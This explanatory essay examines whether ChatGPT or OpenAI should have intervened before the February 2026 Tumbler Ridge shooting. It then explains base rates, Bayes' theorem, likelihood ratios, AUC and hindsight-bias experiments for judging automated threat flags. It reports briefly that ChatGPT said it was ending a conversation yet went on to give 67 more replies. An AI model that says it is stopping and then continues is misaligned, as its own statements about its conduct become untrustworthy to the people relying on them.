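# Base rates and hindsight bias in judging whether an AI should have intervened

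## The question and the case that made it urgent

Some people who commit violent attacks have talked to an AI chatbot beforehand. After the attack, police, reporters and courts read those conversations and ask whether the chatbot, or the company that runs it, should have intervened. An intervention is anything an AI system or its operator does about a user's apparent danger beyond answering normally, from a calming reply to a call to the police. Judging whether one was due requires considering how rare such attacks are among users, how many harmless people wrote much the same things, and how far readers' knowledge of the attack has affected their interpretation, as well as the attacker's conversations themselves.

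Canada's government took up the question after a mass shooting in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier and had not told the police. The facts came out in pieces over most of a year, and the people who made the decision knew only some of them at the time.

### June 2025: a flag, a debate and a ban

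Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios of gun violence, and an automated system flagged the account as possibly dangerous. In a later letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether the account warranted a referral (O'Leary, 2026). A referral is a report that a company makes to the police on its own initiative.

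About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting recounted in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The company told reporters that its threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (AJC, 2026). It saw no credible and imminent planning in the account, so it imposed a ban but did not contact the police. Law360 Canada's *OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge tragedy* points out that Canada's rules on AI did not require a report, so the choice was the company's own.

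OpenAI has since given two reasons for caution about referrals in general: users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police visits can cause a person or family. The magazine Mother Jones also mentions the concern about distress, citing the Journal's reporting.

By June 2025, the police and health services knew things about this user that OpenAI probably did not. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalisation, and she had dropped out of school. In 2023 police went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At some point they also took guns from the home and later returned them, although the authorities say she used different guns in the attack. According to Mother Jones, a referral could have combined this information with what OpenAI knew, but the police already had warnings of their own, and it is hard to know whether one more would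 have prevented the attack.

### February 2026: the attack and the letter

On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. Two days later, OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national police force.

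The earlier ban became public about ten days after the attack. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) is a typical headline from that day. It is accurate, but it describes what happened in June 2025 using facts that emerged later. At the time there was no suspect and no shooting, and OpenAI's staff were dealing with a user who wrote about guns.

Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February, and O’Leary wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, two days after that. Her letter added three facts to the public record:

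- After the attacker's name came out, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company had a system for catching banned users who come back, and that system had missed her.
- OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals "several months ago", with advice from mental health, behavioural and police experts. The new criteria allow for the possibility that a user is about to act even though the conversation contains no target, means or timing.
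- Under these revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

O'Leary also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds. Whether the revised criteria are good depends on what other cases they flag, and she gave no figure for that.

### What came out afterwards

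For months the public knew only that the June 2025 conversations involved "scenarios" of gun violence, a description that could also fit someone writing a thriller. In September 2026 The Canadian Press relayed a magazine report that OpenAI had shut the first account because the user asked about mass killing at a real and well-known place (*‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026). The magazine did not disclose its sources. On 8 December a California court unsealed a complaint by the husband of one of the victims, with long excerpts from the chats. According to McIntyre's *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT* (2026), the complaint alleges that the user went from violent stories about fictional characters in December 2024 to talk of attacks on real places by May 2025, the month before the ban. No court has tested these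 allegations, which come from one of 41 lawsuits over who is to blame.

If the excerpts are accurate, the account held stronger evidence in June 2025 than the first news reports suggested. It is fair to count this against OpenAI's decision, even though it was reported later, because the text already existed when staff made the decision. How much of it the reviewers read in June is a separate question. The second account has no bearing on the June decision, because OpenAI learned of it only after the attack. A reader who learns all of this at once, in December 2026, will find it hard to separate what the first account held in June from what OpenAI discovered later.

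OpenAI disputes the complaint's account and calls the excerpts selective. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a court filing in which the company says ChatGPT refused this user's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. By the company's count, then, the AI system intervened with her repeatedly, and the dispute is about whether the police should also have been warned.

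### From a calming reply to a call to the police

"Should the AI have intervened?" is therefore too loose a question to answer. The possible interventions differ in what they do to the user and in who makes the decision. They run roughly from mildest to gravest:

| Intervention | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalating reply | The chatbot tries to calm the user and suggests a helpline, a professional or someone close | The AI model, as the company trained it |
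| Refusal | The chatbot declines to give instructions, tactics or plans | The AI model, as the company trained it |
| Ending the chat | The conversation closes | The AI model or the software around it |
| Ban | The company shuts the account and may look for the user's other accounts | Company reviewers, with a right of appeal |
| Human review | An employee reads the flagged conversation and what surrounds it | An automated system picks the case; the reviewer decides what comes next |
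| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Someone close to the user receives a warning | The automated system and reviewers, if the user or family has set this up |
| Referral | The police receive information about the user | The company's investigators and lawyers |

The order is debatable. Review is placed this high because a stranger reads what the user may have thought was a private conversation, and the more serious steps depend on what that stranger concludes. It could be placed lower, because it usually happens before a ban and the user may never notice it.

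Even the mild interventions can fail. McIntyre reports one exchange from the complaint in which ChatGPT declined to discuss an attack and said it was ending the conversation. After the user pushed, ChatGPT produced 67 more replies in the same thread.

*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) describes the whole process. Software scans what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless"), lists of known bad content, and AI models that reason about the text. When the software flags something, a trained reviewer looks at the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on a breach of the rules or escalate it. Staff investigate a limited subset of cases more deeply and rate the overall risk against structured criteria, with help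 from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

Since the autumn of 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. If the system and the reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, they may message the parent, though the parent cannot read the conversations. OpenAI also announced a similar feature that lets adults name a trusted contact in advance.

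That account dates from two months after the attack, so it is weak evidence of how things worked in June 2025. The nearest earlier description is a policy summary from August 2025, which Mother Jones quotes. A small team reviewed cases of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and under the policy OpenAI "may" refer a case if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer users who threatened only themselves.

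Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that the investigations team and the legal department, which both report to him, set and apply the standards for referrals. The plaintiffs allege that other executives overruled the safety staff in this case, which Kwon denies.

A referral also differs from answering a police request for data. When a government agency asks for a user's data, OpenAI (2026) commits to disclosing it only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The police already have a suspect or a victim in mind when they make such a request, whereas a referral requires the company to pick the person out from among everyone who uses the product.

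### Measuring how well a flag works

Identifying future attackers is a kind of test, and statisticians have standard terms for how well a test performs. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 10 of whom will attack someone within the next year. (The numbers are invented, and real attackers are far rarer.) An automated system flags 107 accounts, of which 8 belong to future attackers and 99 to people who will not attack anyone.

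The base rate is the share of a defined population that will commit the predicted act within a defined period. Here it is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The rate depends on both the population and the period, so the rate for all users differs from the rate for users who write about guns, and a one-year rate differs from a lifetime rate.

Sensitivity is the share of future attackers whom the system flags, which here is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-attackers whom it flags, which is 99 out of 990, or 10%. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged people who would have attacked, which is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%.

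These numbers are easy to confuse. "The system flags 80% of attackers" sounds much like "80% of the people it flags are attackers", but in this example the second statement overstates the true share by a factor of more than ten. A reviewer deciding what to do about a flagged account needs the precision. People who look back from an attack tend to think of sensitivity, because they start from an attacker and ask whether the system flagged them.

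Suppose one of the eight flagged attackers carries out an attack. Six months earlier, a reviewer read this user's conversation, thought it looked like most of the other 106, and closed the case. An investigator who reads the same conversation after the attack finds the danger obvious and cannot understand how anyone missed it. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known.

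Suppose instead that the investigator admits nobody could have foreseen the attack, but still calls the reviewer's decision bad because people died. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. The reviewer may have closed a dozen similar cases on the same grounds that week, and nobody will complain about those.

Neither bias proves that the reviewer was right. The conversation may have contained an explicit threat on a page the reviewer skipped. Skipping it would have been just as much a failure if the user had never harmed anyone.

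### Dangerous, and distinguishable from the others

In almost every discussion of such a case, people confuse whether this person was dangerous with whether the decision-maker could have told this person apart from the others who looked the same.

For Tumbler Ridge, the answer to the first question is yes, at least by February 2026. It is a little less certain for June 2025, since a person's intentions can form or harden over eight months. That does not answer the second question, and neither would a complete release of the attacker's chats, because half of the evidence is in other people's chats. Answering it would require finding the accounts with similar content that OpenAI's system flagged in the same period and checking what became of their owners.

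There may be many of them. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by the time Mother Jones reported on the case, and a person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety work told the magazine that flagged accounts make up a tiny fraction of all activity. Even one user in 100,000 would be 8,000 people. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today does not help here either, because it concerns a single account whose owner everyone now knows was a killer.

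Experts who seem to contradict each other on this subject are sometimes answering different questions. A leader in threat assessment, the professional practice of judging and managing the danger a particular person poses, told Mother Jones that companies worry about making a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it", which leaves them with a documented concern about someone who may go on to kill. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the same magazine that monitoring of this kind "produces lots of false alarms". Both can be right about the same system, because the first is talking about the user who turns out to be dangerous and German is talking about the other users who are flagged.

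The two questions can also have different answers when no harm follows. A user might name a victim, a weapon and a date, then lose heart and hurt nobody. Any later count of the flags will include that user among the false positives, even though calling the police that day would have been entirely reasonable.

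## Probability theory: why most alarms about rare events are false

Planned lethal attacks are so rare that even an excellent test for future attackers would flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. This is true whether software, a trained reviewer or a psychiatrist does the testing.

### Counting a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, and 1,000 of them will commit a planned lethal attack this year. An automated system that reads every conversation has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are invented.

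The system flags 900 of the 1,000 attackers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 users, which is 999,999 people. Of the 1,000,899 users flagged, 900 are therefore attackers, a precision of 0.09%, or about one in 1,100.

Even if the system caught all 1,000 attackers, precision would rise only to 0.1%. Halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision, because almost everyone on the list comes from the much larger group of harmless people.

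The flag still carries a lot of information. A randomly chosen user has a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker, and a flagged user's chance is 900 times higher, but that is still less than one in a thousand because attackers are so rare.

Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968), in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, made a similar calculation in an American legal debate about confining mentally ill people who had committed no crime. They assumed that one person in 1,000 will kill and that a test distinguishes killers from others with 95% accuracy. Among 100,000 people, the test would flag 95 of the 100 killers and 4,995 of the others, or about 53 harmless people for each killer. They concluded that nobody could justify locking up all 5,090. Their assumed base rate was a thousand times higher than the one in the chatbot example.

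### The same count as a formula

Bayes' theorem is the rule for working backwards from a piece of evidence to the probability of what might have caused it. For a flag, it says:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all users who are flagged attackers. The denominator is the share of all users who are flagged, whether or not they are attackers. With the numbers above, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.000001 and the denominator is that plus 0.001 × 0.999999, which gives 0.09% again.

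A test has no fixed precision, because the formula for precision includes the base rate. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) illustrates this with software that detects AI-written essays. If 100 out of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and the detector flags 95 of them along with 5% of the human-written essays (495), its precision is about 16%. If half the essays are AI-written, the same detector's precision is 95%.

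The figures a company advertises for a safety classifier can mislead because developers often test on a balanced set, with about as many harmful messages as harmless ones, while harmful messages are much rarer in real traffic. *SITO* (2026), an assessment of a commercial service that screens messages for threats to children, warns that a false-positive rate can look small on a balanced set even when most of the flags that reach a moderator are wrong. In medicine, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* and pointed out that many designs compare equal numbers of patients who did and did not harm themselves. This sets the apparent base rate at 50%, and the design alone may explain the high precision in some of these studies.

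### Odds and likelihood ratios

The formula gets clumsy when evidence arrives in pieces, and odds are easier. A one-in-a-million chance is odds of 1 to 999,999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a sign is among future attackers than among everyone else. For a flag, it is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. Bayes' theorem then becomes a single multiplication:

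odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 999,999 by 900 gives 900 to 999,999, matching the two groups in the count. For a flagged person to be as likely as not to be an attacker, the likelihood ratio would have to rise from 900 to 999,999.

A likelihood ratio of a million is hard to achieve. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so the false-positive rate must be one in a million or lower. The whole process could therefore flag at most about 1,000 harmless people out of a billion, even if it caught every attacker.

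*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same equation to the tools that American courts use to decide whether to hold defendants before trial. To be right half the time, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 9 at a base rate of 10%, 49 at 2%, and 99 at 1%. Pollanen puts the tools' actual ratios at about 2 to 6. The equation applies whether the flag comes from a neural network or a judge's intuition.

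He also proves that recalibration does not help. Recalibration adjusts a system's scores so that the probabilities it reports match how often the event happens. The scores can then accurately reflect the system's low precision, but people remain ranked in the same order, so the likelihood ratio at any given cut-off does not change.

A likelihood ratio depends as much on how often harmless people set off an alarm as on how often attackers do. Pollanen gives an invented example of two groups with the same base rate of dangerous people, 3%. A tool counts risk markers such as past arrests, and it catches 62% of the dangerous people in each group. The police watch one group more closely, so each marker appears on the records of 35% of its harmless members, against 15% in the other group. Of the people the tool flags, 11% are dangerous in the closely watched group and 64% in the other. A chatbot's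 classifier could similarly raise more false alarms about crime novelists or people who play war games, because their harmless conversations are full of the words it looks for.

### What a second check adds

Companies have human reviewers check flags before any serious intervention, since nobody proposes to report a million people to the police. Suppose that reviewers in the invented example pass on 80% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the flagged harmless people. That leaves 720 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people, so precision rises to about 6.7%, or one in 15. The review has a likelihood ratio of 80, so the combined likelihood ratio of the machine and the reviewers is 900 × 80, or 72,000.

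That multiplication is valid only if the reviewers can clear 99% of the harmless people *whom the machine has already flagged*, which is much harder than clearing 99% of harmless users in general. The machine flagged these people because their conversations looked dangerous. Perhaps they described a shooting in detail or raged about a former boss, and a reviewer who reacts to the same passages will make the same mistake.

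If the reviewers keep 20% of the false cases, they pass on about 200,000 harmless people along with the 720 attackers. Precision is then about 0.36%, and the review has a likelihood ratio of only 4. A reviewer who only confirmed that the text met the machine's criteria would keep every case, so the review would not improve precision.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Attackers kept | Harmless people kept | Precision |
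|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Machine, then reviewers who react to the same cues | 720 | about 200,000 | 0.36% |
| Machine, then reviewers with independent information | 720 | about 10,000 | 6.7% |

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) provides a small real example of two overlapping checks. It used a word list and a separate moderation signal to look for users who abuse chatbots. Flags were right 39.5% of the time when only the word list fired, 35.0% when both fired, and 8.1% when only the moderation signal fired. Agreement between the two detectors was therefore no more reliable than the word list alone. The comparison is rough, because the people who checked the flags used different definitions for different groups, and abusing a chatbot is very different from violence. Even so, the result is a reason not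 to treat two alarms as twice the evidence.

A second check helps only to the extent that it uses new information. Rereading the flagged message adds little. Reading the rest of the conversation adds more, since it may show that the user is writing a thriller. Facts from outside the chat could add the most. Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, the police knew they had once taken guns from the attacker's home, but OpenAI probably didn't know this.

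Suppose a third check draws on such outside records and keeps 70% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 504 attackers and about 500 harmless people, so each remaining person is slightly more likely than not to be an attacker. But the process has now dropped 496 of the 1,000 attackers, and someone has looked into the private records of more than 10,000 people, nearly all of them harmless.

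### Meehl and Rosen's test of a test

Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, described how the rarity of suicide limits attempts to predict it, and noted that the same limits apply to any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, gave the first full statement of the problem in psychology.

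At that time psychologists were publishing many tests with "cutting scores", above which a patient would receive some diagnosis or prognosis. Meehl and Rosen held that such a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. For most published tests nobody could tell whether they met this standard because, they complained, base rates were "virtually never reported". Meehl and Rosen had also noticed colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as if it were its precision, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later experiment on the same mistake.

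Their standard is very hard to meet when events are rare. On the invented chatbot, someone who predicts that no user will attack anyone makes 1,000 errors in a billion. The machine makes 1,000,099, counting its false alarms and the 100 attackers it misses. Adding independent reviewers cuts this to about 10,280, still about ten times as many as ignoring the conversations would produce. The total falls below 1,000 only with the third check, which brings it to 996.

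Flagging attackers produces fewer errors than predicting "harmless" for everyone only when precision, the share of flags that are correct, is above 50%. Each flag changes a prediction from "harmless" to "attacker", so if fewer than half of the flags are correct, they add more errors than they remove.

But counting errors this way gives them all equal weight, and missing a massacre is much worse than wasting ten minutes of a reviewer's time. A flag with a precision of 1% may be worth acting on if the action is mild, so Meehl and Rosen's standard is too strict for deciding whether to intervene. It is a good standard for deciding what to say about a person, because when a flag's precision is below 50%, the claim "this user will attack someone" is more likely to be false than true.

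### What exactly is the flag predicting?

A much larger share of alarms are correct when the predicted event is more common. The table below applies the machine and the independent reviewers to three events, again with invented base rates. A "real threat" means that the user sincerely intends, at the time of writing, to seriously hurt someone, whether or not they ever try.

| Predicted event, within a year | Base rate | Precision after the machine | Precision after independent review |
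|---|---|---|---|
| Planned lethal attack | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 6.7% |
| Real threat | 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% | 88% |
| Any serious assault | 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 99% |

The bottom row is too optimistic. For it to be right, the machine would have to detect future assaults as well as it detects planned attacks, but many assaults are sudden fights that leave no trace in a chat beforehand. The row for real threats is more believable because the machine and the reviewers are judging something that already exists when they read the conversation, rather than guessing what the user will do in six months.

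A company and its critic could therefore both be right when the company says that most of its referrals concern real threats and the critic says that almost none of the people referred would have killed anyone. If 100,000 users make real threats and all 1,000 attackers are among them, 99% of those users do not carry out an attack.

Evaluators can unintentionally make a tool look more useful for predicting a rare outcome than it is by reporting how well it predicts a more common one. Pollanen notes that many published evaluations do this. According to him, between 20% and 30% of American defendants are re-arrested for something before trial, but in most places only 2% to 5% are re-arrested for a violent felony. In 1968, Livermore and his co-authors knew of groups in which 50% to 80% of members would commit some crime within a short time, and saw no contradiction between that and their claim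 that nobody could pick out killers.

The base rate also depends on the time window. OpenAI's stated threshold for a referral in June 2025 was an *imminent* risk. If the 1,000 invented attacks are spread evenly over the year, only about 19 fall in any given week, so the base rate for an attack this week is about a fiftieth of the yearly one. Spittal and colleagues give a less extreme case. About 6.5% of patients leaving a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. For a test with a likelihood ratio of 20, precision drops from 58% over the year to 30% over the four weeks. Signs that appear only just before an attack would have a higher likelihood ratio for the short window, which could offset some of the loss in precision.

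### The area under the curve

Developers of prediction tools often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, usually shortened to AUC, instead of precision or a likelihood ratio.

A typical system gives each person a score and flags anyone who scores above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more attackers but also flags more harmless people. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for random guessing. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* describes this area as the probability that a randomly selected offender scores higher than a randomly selected non-offender.

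That comparison takes one person from each group, however large the groups are, so the base rate doesn't affect the result. Pollanen estimates that an area of 0.70 corresponds to a precision of about 70% when 50% of people will do the thing predicted, about 25% when 10% will, and about 10% when 3% will.

The billion-user machine would score very well on this measure, even though its precision is only 0.09%. Its one known cut-off has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and joining that point to the two corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of 0.95. That area means that, on average, 5% of harmless users, or 50 million people, score higher than a randomly chosen attacker.

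Another problem with the area under the ROC curve is that it summarizes performance over every cut-off, including impractical ones that would flag half the users. For rare events, only the far left of the curve is usable, where the false-positive rate is below about one in a thousand. That region can contribute at most 0.001 to the total area, so a system that performs very well there and one that performs very badly could have areas that are identical to two decimal places.

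Real systems show the same gap between area under the ROC curve and precision. Spittal and colleagues found pooled areas from 0.69 to 0.93 for algorithms that predict suicide and self-harm, with precision between 6% and 17%. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* reports an area of 0.77 for a model that predicts suicidal behaviour. At a cut-off where the model did not flag 90% of the patients without suicidal behaviour, 2% of its flags were correct.

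### The people who get flagged are not a random sample

The main objection to this argument is that nobody is judging random users. A person who spends several evenings describing a massacre to a chatbot is not a one-in-a-million case, so it seems perverse to start from the base rate for all users.

The objection is right that a higher base rate can greatly increase a test's precision. Spittal and colleagues show this for a test with a likelihood ratio of 10. Its precision is 0.1% when it predicts suicide within a year in the general population, and 17% when it predicts suicide among people who have just left hospital after harming themselves. In that group, another episode of self-harm is far more common than suicide, and the test predicts it with 66% precision.

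A moderately higher base rate helps much less. Livermore and colleagues considered a group that kills at five times the normal rate. Confining everyone in it would lock up 199 harmless people for each killer. Their 95% accurate test would still flag about ten harmless people in the group for each killer.

Estimates of a chatbot alarm's precision can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 10 million of the billion users write about violence at some length, and that all 1,000 attackers are among them. The base rate in this group is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than for users in general. If the machine's likelihood ratio of 900 already reflects writing about violence, applying it to this group's odds counts that writing twice and wrongly gives a precision of 8.3%.

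But the machine already selects for writing about violence. If all of its false alarms come from these 10 million people, its false-positive rate among them is 10%, and its likelihood ratio is 9. The base rate is a hundred times higher than before and the likelihood ratio a hundred times lower, so precision is still 0.09%, because the list contains exactly the same people. Singh (2013) argues more generally that sensitivity and the rate of correct negatives can themselves shift with the base rate, contrary to what many users of these tests believe.

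The 8.3% would be correct if the group were defined by information the machine does not read, such as a record of serious violence, and if the machine still flagged only 0.1% of the harmless people in it. Independent review would then raise precision to 88%. So the objection holds to the extent that the higher starting point comes from separate information. A second check also needs separate information to add much.

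A related objection is that the base rate is too low because it leaves out would-be attackers who were stopped in time. Pollanen answers this for defendants awaiting trial by supposing that the true rate is 6%, double the observed 3%. The likelihood ratio needed for even odds then falls from 32 to about 16. On the invented chatbot, where the base rate is one in a million, doubling the number of would-be attackers to 2,000 would still leave the required likelihood ratio at about 500,000.

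The starting probability changes far more when someone else has already singled out the person. If a mother tells the police that her son has bought a rifle and talks about his old school, and the police then ask a company for his chats, they are investigating one person rather than searching among a billion users. A conversation about guns in his account could reasonably settle whether he is a threat, but the owner of an unreported account containing the same conversation would still very probably be harmless.

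## Experiments: how knowing the outcome changes the reading of warning signs

Anyone who rereads a flagged conversation after an attack knows something the original reviewer didn't, which is that the attack happened. Since the 1970s psychologists have measured how this kind of knowledge affects judgement, usually by giving two groups the same facts and telling only one the outcome. Some of these experiments concern decisions similar to OpenAI's in June 2025, such as how a therapist handled a patient who might become violent.

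### One war with four endings

The first experiments are in Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. About 370 students at two Israeli universities read short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. One group learned nothing about how the war ended. For each of the four other groups, Fischhoff added a sentence presenting a different ending as the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been.

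| Ending of the war | Average estimate without knowing the ending | Average estimate by students who believed this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so three of the four groups were told a false outcome, and each still rated the outcome it was told as more likely. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the four events, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

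He also asked the students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and those who knew no ending rated it 4.28. This result matters more for chat logs than the percentages do, because a log may contain gun scenarios, homework and complaints about a parent, and knowing the outcome affects which of these a reader counts as warning signs.

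In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to this work, Fischhoff says Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the work. She described how people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals that were hidden among many meaningless ones.

The first experiment may not show bias, because a student who believes that the British won has apparently learned something about the war and might reasonably revise an estimate. The next two experiments make that explanation much less plausible. Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Knowing the ending still raised their estimates for it by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who did not know what had happened. Those who knew an ending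 guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. A court or a journalist has much the same task, since they have to work out how things looked to somebody who did not know the ending.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs's review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) divides the bias into three parts. In the first, distorted memory, people misremember what they predicted. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. An employee who sincerely remembers predicting an attack may be making the same mistake, so an objection in an email from the time is better evidence than a remembered one.

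The second part of hindsight bias is a sense that the event had to happen. This sense grows stronger the better people can explain the event. Even a surprising outcome can seem inevitable if people find a story that explains it. Roese and Vohs trace this to the way people simplify causes. When people think about the future, they can see that many causes might lead to many results, but when they look back, they start from one result and search for what led to it. Someone who reads back through an attacker's chats after a school shooting will find a path to it, without looking for the other outcomes that might have followed the same chats.

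The third part is foreseeability, the belief that one would have seen the outcome coming. This depends partly on what people want to believe. According to Roese and Vohs, people who felt in control of a situation that went badly tend to say they could not have known, while bystanders tend to say they knew all along. A company's staff would therefore probably understate how foreseeable an attack was, and outside critics would probably overstate it. Experiments suggest that the three parts have partly different causes, although Roese and Vohs call the evidence for separating them sparse.

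Knowing the outcome can also change what people remember reading. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, participants read about a romantic encounter, which in one version ended in rape. A week later, people who had read that version misremembered earlier details in ways that fit the ending. People who discuss an attacker's chats from memory or from a news summary could be adding warning signs that the chats did not contain.

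News writing may encourage hindsight bias. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), annotators looked for passages that make an outcome seem predictable in retrospect and found some in 11 of 50 English-language articles on subjects such as climate change and the war in Ukraine. The annotators often disagreed about exactly which words had this effect, so the figure is rough.

### Verdicts on other people's decisions

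The experiment closest to a chatbot company's position is in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (Labine and Labine, 1996). It concerns a duty that American law places on therapists under *Tarasoff*, a 1976 ruling by California's highest court. A therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect potential victims.

In one experiment, 297 members of the public read about a therapist treating a patient. In one version the patient became violent, in another the patient did not, and a third gave no outcome. Respondents who read about violence were more likely to find the therapist negligent than those in either other group. They also rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable.

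People who read the violent ending were more likely to find the therapist negligent than people who weren't told the outcome. Comparing only violent and peaceful endings would not have established this, because the gap might have come from people being too kind to therapists whose patients stayed peaceful. The therapist's position differs from a chatbot company's, though, because a therapist knows a patient personally and may see that patient for months, while a company's reviewer reads text by a stranger.

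Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) compared a decision about a precaution with a later verdict on the same decision. In the study, 76 Stanford undergraduates watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Some played members of a city committee deciding whether to pay for an operator who would watch the bridge all winter and raise it if ice or debris began to dam the river. Others played jurors in a lawsuit. In their version, the city had not hired an operator, and in the first winter a barge had lodged under the bridge and caused a flood that damaged a bakery.

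Both groups heard nearly identical evidence. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood about $1 million. A well-known American negligence rule requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. This gave the students an exact threshold of a 10% chance of a flood in any year, above which the city should hire the operator.

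Six of the 25 committee members (24%) voted to hire, while 15 of the 26 jurors (57.7%) found the city liable for not hiring. Most jurors faulted a choice that three quarters of the committee had made on the same evidence, even though the jurors had been instructed to consider only what the city knew at the time.

With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 59 percentage points. Kamin and Rachlinski also admit that a trial, unlike a committee meeting, invites people to assign blame. Many of the students' probability estimates were just above or below 10%, so some students may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to match. The committee may also have been wrong, because people underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. Even then, a defendant who took the precautions that looked reasonable beforehand would lose in court.

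Hindsight bias also affects professionals. In an online experiment, 235 American psychiatrists read about two invented patients, one thinking of suicide and the other of killing somebody. In each case a psychiatrist let the patient leave. About half the participants learned that the first patient shot himself two days later and that the second stabbed a man to death within a week. They rated the risk at the time of release higher than did the participants who weren't told what happened.

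Their verdicts on negligence, however, did not differ significantly. The investigators called this "a somewhat reassuring result", according to *Hindsight May Compromise Expert-Witness Objectivity*, a news report on the study. It is only weakly reassuring, because psychiatrists outside the professional body for forensic work leaned towards finding negligence when they knew the outcome, and the study had too few of them to tell whether that was chance. Knowing the outcome did not significantly raise the forensic psychiatrists' risk ratings, but even without it they rated the patients as more dangerous than other psychiatrists did. Their training may have protected them from hindsight bias or made them more cautious about all patients.

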